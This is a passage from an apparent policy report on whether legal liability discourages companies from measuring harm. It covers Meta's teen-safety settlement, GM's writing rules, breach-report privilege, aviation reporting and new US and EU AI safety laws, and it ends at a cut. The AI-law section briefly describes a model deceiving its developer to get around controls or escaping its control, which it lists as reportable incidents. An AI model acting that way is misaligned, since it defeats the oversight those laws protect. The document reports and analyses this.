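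The settlement's most important provision for measurement is Section II.F.3, which requires Meta to regularly evaluate how often teenagers have harmful experiences on its platforms. The settlement also requires Meta to continue its user research. Neither the Los Angeles verdict nor the New Mexico order contains similar requirements. The New Mexico order's only measurement target concerns how much new child abuse material Meta detects.

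If Meta measures harmful experiences by counting views of rule-breaking posts, it will produce something close to the prevalence metrics that New Mexico's judge found inadequate. Asking teenagers what happened to them would in effect revive the 2021 survey. That would not be expensive, since 10,000 randomly chosen respondents in each round would be just enough to detect a fall from 13 to 12 percent in the share who had received unwanted advances.

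An independent auditor has to approve Meta's choice of metrics. Meta and a committee of up to six state attorneys general choose the auditor together. The auditor can interview staff, examine raw data and internal documents, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, the auditor works from benchmarks the company supplies.

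The auditor sees only material that is not privileged. Meta could not withhold a table of survey answers just by sending it to its legal department, but it could usually withhold an analysis its lawyers had commissioned for a lawsuit. Thousands of individuals and school districts are still suing, so Meta can plausibly say that much of its research on teenagers is preparation for those cases. This limit gives Meta a reason to have its lawyers commission the research on the most awkward questions.

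The full audit reports stay confidential, and the public gets only summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents would therefore be unlikely to see the data they need to judge the risk. Bejar, who had testified at the trial, said the level of harm "must be independently measured" and that Meta should have to achieve results as well as adopt safeguards.

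There is a case for some secrecy. If Meta had to publish every bad figure immediately, it would have more reason to choose metrics that produce good ones, and the auditor would have to resist that pressure each time. But confidentiality does not give the reports legal privilege. Other claimants will probably ask for them in discovery, so Meta may worry about their contents almost as much as if they were public.

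Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that Meta also intends to share data with an independent foundation for research on social media. How useful this is will depend on which data Meta shares. Researchers could count cruel comments in a collection of posts, but to estimate harm they would need to link usage records to surveys to learn which teenagers saw those comments and how they felt afterwards.

An injunction in the settlement forbids Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. Combined with Section II.F.3, it could make Meta's own evaluations evidence against the company. For example, if an evaluation found that a filter for unwanted messages made no difference to how many teenagers received them, and Meta kept advertising the filter as effective, it would risk breaching a court order.

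New Mexico stayed out of the deal. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the settlement didn't go as far as what his state had already won (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). But the settlement's time limit for teenagers is stricter, generally two hours a day, while New Mexico's 90 hours a month works out at about three. The other states also did clearly better on measurement, because their settlement includes an independent auditor and the New Mexico judge refused to appoint a monitor. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key part of the agreement, though nobody thinks the provision is perfect.

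### Did the lawsuits make Meta study less?

The outcome looks like a warning to other companies, because Meta paid researchers to look for harm and claimants then used their work against it. Several former employees say that Meta had concluded well before the verdicts that researching harm was a legal risk.

In September 2025 four current and former employees gave Congress documents about Meta's research on virtual reality. Two of them, the researchers Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. They said Meta had tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021. Lawyers began screening such studies. According to the documents, staff could reduce the risk of such research by involving a lawyer, so that the work might be privileged,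 or by writing up their findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal".

Sattizahn also described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in Meta's virtual reality. Sattizahn said his manager then ordered the recording and written notes deleted.

Meta called the allegations a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete information about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. That could explain why Meta deleted a recording, but it is a weaker reason for keeping no anonymous note that the incident had been reported. The studies show that research continued, but the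 total doesn't indicate which questions the lawyers turned down or what they removed from the reports.

A ruling in Washington, D.C. the following month provides more direct evidence. The District of Columbia, which is suing Meta for misleading consumers, sought messages in which the company's lawyers advised staff about research on teenagers. The lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their findings to reduce Meta's potential liability. Such advice is normally privileged, but Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand it over under the *crime-fraud exception*, which removes the privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud.

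Meta said that these were routine conversations between lawyers and their client, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. To apply the exception, the judge only had to find that the District had made a sufficient initial showing, not that Meta had committed fraud. Even so, the motive is unusually clear, because the lawyers stated the fear of liability that outsiders have to infer in most accounts of companies avoiding research.

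On 29 March 2026, days after the two verdicts, CNBC reported that Meta and other technology companies had been cutting back research into the effects of their products. The verdicts probably did not cause the cuts, since a company could hardly have planned and made them in less than a week. The companies may have been responding to the lawsuits themselves, which began to multiply in 2022.

They may equally have been responding to the leaks. Haugen's documents damaged Meta's reputation before any jury had seen them, and a company that fears leaks will restrict who can read its research even if nobody can sue. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the leak did so much harm partly by leading state attorneys general to open an investigation within weeks and later sue.

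Meta may also have cut research to save money. It laid off about 11,000 people in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 job cuts the next spring, across many kinds of work. Research that does not lead to a product is an obvious target during layoffs. But saving money does not explain why lawyers edited the findings of the researchers who remained.

Meta halted the Facebook study before Haugen's leak and before most of the lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Meta attributes the decision to the study's method. If that explanation is wrong, fear of bad publicity is a more likely motive than fear of liability.

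The New Mexico court record contains some of the strongest evidence against a general retreat from research. "Late Night Use" dates from August 2022, after the first lawsuits had been filed. In June 2023 Meta's researchers wrote in another presentation that "teens have worse integrity experiences than adults" ("integrity" is the industry's word for safety from abuse and harmful content). They added that engagement played an especially large part in ranking what teenagers saw. Nearly two years after the leaks, staff were still looking for problems and recording some of them in words a jury could understand.

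On this evidence, liability probably affected how Meta's researchers wrote up and shared their findings more than whether they did the research. It may also have prevented studies that nobody can now identify, because a proposal that a lawyer rejects in a meeting leaves little trace. A year-by-year list of the studies staff proposed, and what happened to each, would help settle this. Only Meta could compile that list, and its lawyers would have good reason to advise against it.

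## Evidence from other industries

Carmakers, chemical companies, hospitals and lenders have faced legal pressure like Meta's for decades. Researchers have studied some of these industries more systematically, and governments have tried several remedies.

### How jurors treat a company that weighed the risk

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The victims' lawyers had a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer, Edward Ivey, valued a life at $200,000 and put the cost of fatal fuel fires at $2.40 per car. A safer position for the tank would have cost $8.59. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) reports that a GM lawyer who found the memo in 1981 wrote that Ivey's papers were potentially among the most damaging the company could ever have to produce. The lawyer's note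 also came out in discovery. The judge upheld the verdict but reduced the damages.

The jury may have been punishing GM for the calculation or for the decision that followed. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) estimates that, with a realistic value for each life, moving the tank was worth about $77 per car. By that estimate, GM both wrote down its calculation and made the wrong decision.

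In Viscusi's experiments, 695 Americans eligible for jury service (489 in the first study and 206 in a sequel) read about a carmaker that had declined to spend $40 million on a design change that would have prevented ten expected deaths. In the story, courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation for a death. Each group read a different version and then decided whether to add punitive damages.

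| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis using the road-safety regulator's value, $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

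People wanted to punish the company about as often whether or not it had done an analysis, but an analysis could make the award ten times larger. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the value the company had placed on a life as a figure their award had to exceed.

Awards like these would give a carmaker a strong reason not to do the analysis. If all ten families sued and each received the median award, a company that declined the redesign without an analysis would pay $18 million, much less than the $40 million redesign. A company that declined it after an analysis using the regulator's figure would pay $108 million, so it would do better to spend the $40 million, even though the regulator's own method would not justify the change.

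However, the company refused the safety improvement in every version, so the experiments do not show that jurors punish a company for finding a danger and fixing it. Participants also answered a survey instead of sitting through a trial. Vidmar, a law professor at Duke, challenged the tort-reform claims in a 2002 book that Viscusi co-wrote, partly because such simulations leave out much of what happens in court. Judges may also restrain juries. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors. In one of the cases that prompted the research, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a minivan door latch, and a federal appeals court threw out the award in 2001.

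The experiments measure how jurors react, not what companies do. Viscusi found no recent safety analyses by carmakers and thinks past verdicts contributed to this. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has stopped weighing risks or has only stopped writing down its conclusions.

### Toxic chemicals and research nobody does

Carmakers usually hear about fatal crashes, but someone who gets cancer 20 years after working with a solvent needs scientific studies to show what caused it, and the manufacturer is often in the best position to pay for them. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that tort law therefore rewards manufacturers for not testing, because claimants can't prove causation without studies and a bad result could bring thousands of claims. She proposed shifting the burden of proof to manufacturers that had skipped basic safety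 tests.

A 1998 review by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers some evidence of the ignorance she describes. The agency checked what was publicly known about nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest volumes. It found a full set of basic toxicity data for only 7 percent, and none at all for 43 percent.

This is probably the strongest evidence in any industry that companies looked less for harm, but it does not show how much of the gap was due to liability. Testing is expensive, and Congress had let most existing chemicals stay on the market without it. Companies also held some of the missing studies privately. Federal law requires chemical companies to report evidence of substantial risks but does not generally require them to look for it. In 1991 the EPA offered capped penalties to companies that searched their files for studies they should have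 reported, and it received more than 10,000. The offer greatly increased disclosure but gave companies no financial incentive to run new tests.

Companies can also influence what other people find. According to *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024), many companies have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that claimants need. When the stakes are high, they also pay to discredit public research, according to *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, the Center for Effective Government's summary of Wagner's earlier work. Counting published studies would not reveal this problem, because a company that wants to create doubt may publish many.

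### Breach investigations without reports

When hackers break into a company's network, the company has to find out how they did it, so liability has more effect on what investigators write than on whether they investigate.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. Lawyers often run investigations of cybersecurity breaches because their involvement may make the findings privileged, meaning the company can withhold them in a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a breach, and some lawyers responded by asking for fewer reports. About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed normally told investigators not to write one. One said the share of cases with a written report had fallen from about 75 percent before the ruling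 to at most 25 percent. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

Several lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. If an investigator lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, a claimant could use the list against the client after the next breach. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough. Investigators disagreed because staff leave, a list of 7,000 network addresses is no use read aloud, and technology managers find it harder to argue for a bigger budget without a report. Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report if the company had good security, so reports were least likely after the breaches people could learn the most from.

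Interviewees were much less worried that companies would avoid security testing before a breach. Lawyers softened the wording of assessments and removed alarming red labels, but most interviewees thought the risk of companies skipping the tests was more theoretical than real, because preventing an attack mattered far more than avoiding a damaging document. Some lawyers did think the lack of legal privilege might deter a few clients from testing.

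The study is good evidence that lawyers discourage people from writing things down, but weaker evidence of how common the practice is. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish prevalence or cause. They also did not interview companies' in-house lawyers, who might know more about tests that nobody commissioned.

### What General Motors told its staff not to write

GM's ignition-switch defect is an example of how a habit of not writing things down can make a danger harder to find. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models could slip out of the "run" position while the car was being driven, which cut the engine and could stop the airbags from inflating. Engineers were discussing stalls by 2004, but GM didn't begin its recall until February 2014. It initially linked 13 deaths to the defect, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

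Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told the Senate that GM had hired him as an outside lawyer to find out why the recall had taken so long. According to his report, which Jennings and Trautman quote at length, some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Valukas could not find a lawyer who had given that instruction or a document that contained it. Staff had passed the instruction on to one another for years.

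In 2008, GM trained employees to "write smart" and to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". A list of words to avoid included "dangerous", "safety", "failure", "deathtrap", "Corvair-like" (after an earlier GM car with a notorious safety record) and "you're toast". The road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2014), criticised GM for discouraging words that engineers need when they suspect a problem.

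One training example was about looking for harm as well as describing it. A manager at another carmaker had warned in a memo that a survey could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored", and a claimant's lawyer had used the memo in court. The slide presented this as a lesson in careful writing, but an engineer could easily have concluded that the survey itself was a mistake.

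Viscusi thinks fear of litigation probably shaped this culture, though he acknowledges that the causal link is unknown. GM also had more ordinary failings. The Valukas report, quoted in Center for Auto Safety (2014), found that staff did not generally regard a stall as a safety problem, because the driver could still steer to the side of the road. The engineers who considered the complaints in 2004 and 2005 did not know that the airbags would be off. In 2006, another engineer approved a change to the switch without telling his colleagues, which misled later investigators.

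GM's staff kept looking for the defect for years, but without proper notes or frank descriptions, each group found it harder to use what another had learned. Lawsuits also helped expose the defect. In a case over the death of a Georgia driver, an engineer denied under oath that he had approved the change, but documents later showed that he had signed off on it.

### Environmental self-audits

American environmental law is a useful test of remedies because governments tried different ones at about the same time. Oregon gave companies a privilege for environmental audits in 1993. More than 20 states followed with a privilege, immunity from penalties, or both.

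The EPA opposed privilege and reduced penalties instead. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. It may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules.

There is little evidence that the state laws led to more auditing. A 1998 survey of manufacturers by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that the laws made no real difference to whether companies audited or disclosed. Privilege mainly protected companies that were auditing anyway. This fits Arlen and Kraakman's prediction that privilege would give companies poor incentives to investigate.

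Inspections and immunity seem to have more influence on whether companies report their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations under the EPA policy if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement. They were also more likely to report if state law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) likewise found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose hazardous-waste violations, and that those that disclosed then faced fewer inspections.

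A manager who expects an inspection has a reason to look for violations first, but these studies count disclosures, not audits. Some companies may have disclosed problems they already knew about to avoid scrutiny from regulators. Toffel and Short (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance, which suggests that some had discovered new problems. But Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance among Michigan manufacturers.

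Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies reported were typically less serious than those the EPA found itself, and that many concerned paperwork. Reduced penalties can encourage a company to report a missing form without giving it enough reason to look for a leaking tank.

### Confidential reports from pilots and hospitals

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

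The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme the next year. It soon decided that pilots would trust the scheme more if NASA, which can't punish them, collected the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details. The FAA can't use a report for enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

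NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme has received more than two million reports, many of them about near misses. It almost certainly brought more safety problems to light, although it is hard to say how many crashes it prevented. Claimants can read the anonymous versions of the reports but can't tie one to a particular pilot. They lose little by this, since most of the reports would not otherwise exist.

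Airlines also run their own programmes, whose reports could be much more useful in a lawsuit. Courts have disagreed about whether claimants can get them. A federal judge ruled in 1997 that such reports had a qualified privilege, in a case over a crash near Cali, Colombia, but another refused to grant one in 2008, in a case over a crash in Kentucky.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals a stronger privilege. If a hospital analyses an error for a registered patient safety organisation, a patient who sues generally can't obtain the analysis. She can still get her medical records and question the staff, but she may never see the hospital's explanation of what went wrong.

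The hospital scheme seems to have achieved less than the aviation one. Government reviewers checked the records of Medicare patients treated in October 2008, shortly before the scheme was fully running, and found that hospital reporting systems had missed 86 percent of cases of harm. A review of patients treated in October 2018 found that hospitals had missed about half. The two reviews are not strictly comparable, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In the earlier review, cases often went unreported because staff had not recognised the event as something to report, a problem that confidentiality does not solve.

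Hospitals may also overestimate the legal danger of admitting mistakes. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no control group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere, but openness at least did not lead to a large increase in lawsuits.

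### Mandatory early warnings for cars and medical devices

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after Firestone tyre failures killed many people, mostly in Ford Explorers. The Act requires carmakers to send NHTSA regular counts of claims for deaths and injuries, along with complaints, warranty claims and reports from dealers. The public can see the death and injury claims, but much of the rest is confidential.

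A company can comply with a reporting law only if it correctly counts the harms people report to it. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014. It blamed data-entry errors, faulty computer codes and an overly narrow reading of the law. In 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million, and later that year Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay the same amount, partly for under-reporting.

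Reports are of little use if nobody connects them. The US Department of Transportation says that NHTSA reviewed data on airbags in the Cobalt in 2007 and 2010, and both times decided it had too little to open a formal investigation. In 2011 a GM investigator searched the TREAD database incorrectly and missed deaths in two other models with the faulty switch. According to Jennings and Trautman, GM did not discover those deaths until after the first recall in 2014. GM later admitted in NHTSA's consent order that it had broken the law by failing to report the defect in time, and paid the maximum fine of $35 million.

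Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days. In 1986 the Government Accountability Office estimated that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals. Congress then required hospitals to report too, and largely barred claimants from using a hospital's report as evidence in court. This protection removes one legal reason not to report, but reporting still depends on hospital staff suspecting that a device is at fault.

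Manufacturers also report some events late. Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined more than four million reports from 2019 to 2022 and found that about 71 percent arrived on time and 9 percent came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Reporting duties have increased disclosure, since regulators and researchers can study millions of events that would otherwise have stayed in company files. They do less to help detect harm, because a company that receives few complaints has little to report, even if people complain rarely because complaining is difficult.

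### Whether lenders can measure discrimination

Sometimes the law prevents a company from measuring a harm. To discourage discrimination, US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race when people apply for car loans, credit cards or other non-mortgage credit. A lender that follows these rules can't directly check whether it rejects black applicants more often than similar white ones.

By contrast, most large mortgage lenders have had to record and report applicants' race since 1990. The early data showed that minority applicants were more than twice as likely to be rejected, but left out credit histories and other facts that might explain the gap. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore collected this information for about 3,000 applications. Munnell and colleagues (1992) estimated that minority applicants with the same characteristics as white applicants would be rejected 17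 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for white applicants. Economists argued about the method for years, but they would have had little data on the question without the reporting requirement.

For car loans, regulators have had to estimate a borrower's race from surname and address. In 2013 they used such estimates in a $98 million settlement with Ally, a large car lender. Industry critics said the method counted too many borrowers as black, a claim that is hard to check without data on borrowers' actual race. The GAO had warned in 2008 that the lack of data made discrimination in these loans harder to detect. In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to collect data on small-business loans, but 15 years later lenders still did not have to report it.

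Lenders have a privilege for some voluntary tests, such as sending people of different races to ask for the same loan. The privilege applies only if the lender takes corrective action when a test shows a likely violation, so a lender can't use it to hide a problem it has decided to ignore. It covers only the results of such tests, not an analysis of the lender's ordinary loan files. The lending privilege is better designed than the state audit privileges, though there is little public evidence on how many lenders use it.

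### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires employers to check whether their hiring software may discriminate. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools must commission an independent audit each year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares the rates at which the software selects people of each sex and race. If the software passes 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

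The audit needs data on applicants' race, but many applicants decline to give it, and the city doesn't let auditors infer it from names. If few applicants answer, the employer may have to use test data instead of its own hiring records.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software does, so an employer that says its recruiters make the final decision can avoid the audit.

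Liability gives employers a reason not to publish the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools. An audit showing that a tool selected one group at 0.7 times the rate of the most-selected group could help a rejected applicant sue under discrimination law, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation, although violations can accumulate daily. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The law led those employers to measure bias, but the public did not see the results.

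Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants who get no reply rarely know that software rejected them.

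## What the law now makes AI developers test and publish

New York City's hiring law prescribes the ratio that an auditor must calculate, but the newest laws on advanced AI mostly let developers choose their own tests. These laws require developers to plan how they will assess severe risks, publish the plan and some of the results, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

Developers were already doing much of this voluntarily. Before release, they run *model evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, they may test whether the model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, or how it responds to a user who mentions suicide. Developers report many of the results in a *system card*, a document they publish with the model.

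### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the law does not set rigid testing rules, so each developer explains its own methods. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law's aim as building evidence for future regulation.

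The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, but one is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to report deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Without that exception, a company that ran more of these tests would have more incidents to report.

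Developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

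New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). She had objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The original bill would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which California does not require. New York now requires the same frameworks and reports as California and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

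New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), gives it as 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the 72 hours start only when the company reaches that conclusion, a slow internal investigation delays the deadline. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the state may learn of one before the company reports it. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act, so injured people cannot sue under it.

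### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and document the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

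A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives the details. Signatories must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model, but must publish summaries only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

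| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | Framework and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries, where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
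| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Europe's duty to report incidents is broader than its duty to test. One person's death can be a serious incident, and under the code a developer should send a first report within ten days of learning that its model was involved. In Europe, a developer could therefore have to report a suicide in which its chatbot played a part. The same death would probably not count as an incident under SB 53, because neither a catastrophe nor the developer's loss of control over the model caused it.

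California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured users sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Like a count of removed posts, this figure measures the company's activity. It will rise if more users are suicidal, if detection improves, or if the chatbot starts sending crisis numbers to people who are merely sad.

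### Lawsuits over individual users

The best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies concern harms that SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly leave out. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

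Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury considered what the company had tested.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but the conversations continued. The Raines also alleged that OpenAI shortened safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to a week. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

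Many other families have since sued. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed four complaints against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in addition to the dozen it had already filed, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Section 230 probably protects chatbot companies less than it protects social networks, because the companies' own models write the answers.

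### How an evaluation result works in court

In October 2025, OpenAI tested two versions of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new version behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous one. Suppose someone had died after using the previous version and the family had sued.

The family would use the 77 percent figure to argue that the harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew its model failed in almost a quarter of the test conversations. OpenAI would reply, fairly, that it had deliberately chosen hard cases, so the model's error rate in ordinary use was much lower.

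The 91 percent result would help the family show that a safer design was feasible, if OpenAI could have built it before the death. Rule 407 might keep the later improvement out of evidence, but probably not the tests behind it.

Test results can also support a claim that the company failed to warn users or their families. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If its tests had revealed this problem much earlier, the family could argue that OpenAI should have told parents then. For punitive damages, the family would need to know what managers did with the result. Releasing a model after a bad test without trying to fix the problem looks like conscious disregard for users' safety, while delaying the launch would be good evidence for the company.

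A good test score does not always help a company much against a legal claim. If OpenAI had tested its model only on single questions, even a perfect score would be a weak defense against a claim about a conversation that lasted months.

Chatbot cases also differ from claims about like counts in what evidence victims already have. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote to the user, so a family that can open the account may need few internal documents. Some chatbot claims may well exceed the one-in-four chance of success at which testing became worthwhile in the manufacturer example, in which case the developer would be better off testing. But the family still has to prove that the person would otherwise have lived, which a transcript cannot establish.

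### What companies have measured since

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of its 800 million active users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent (1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

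For anything this rare, the estimate depends heavily on how accurately the software classifies conversations. Suppose 0.05 percent of users are planning suicide, and the software flags all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. The estimate would be about 0.15 percent, three times the true rate. Judging the chatbot's answers is also difficult. OpenAI reported that the clinicians who graded them agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

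The figures do not show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone, since people may turn to it because they are already in crisis. The figures are still more informative than a count of blocked messages, and no law required OpenAI to publish them.

OpenAI also promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. The GPT-5.1 system card, published the next month, included both. These tests use prepared conversations, so they measure how the model responds but cannot show whether the number of users in distress is rising or falling.

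Other research comes closer to measuring the effect on users. In March 2025, before the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week experiment with 981 adults. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more reported more loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

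In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published a study of 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They found that about one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality.

Character Technologies responded to the pressure mainly by withdrawing part of its service. In November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, much as Craigslist closed its personal ads after FOSTA. The change may have protected some teenagers, but it also gives the company fewer chances to learn how such conversations affect them.

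### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed six people at the local secondary school and died there. The attack would fall short of SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

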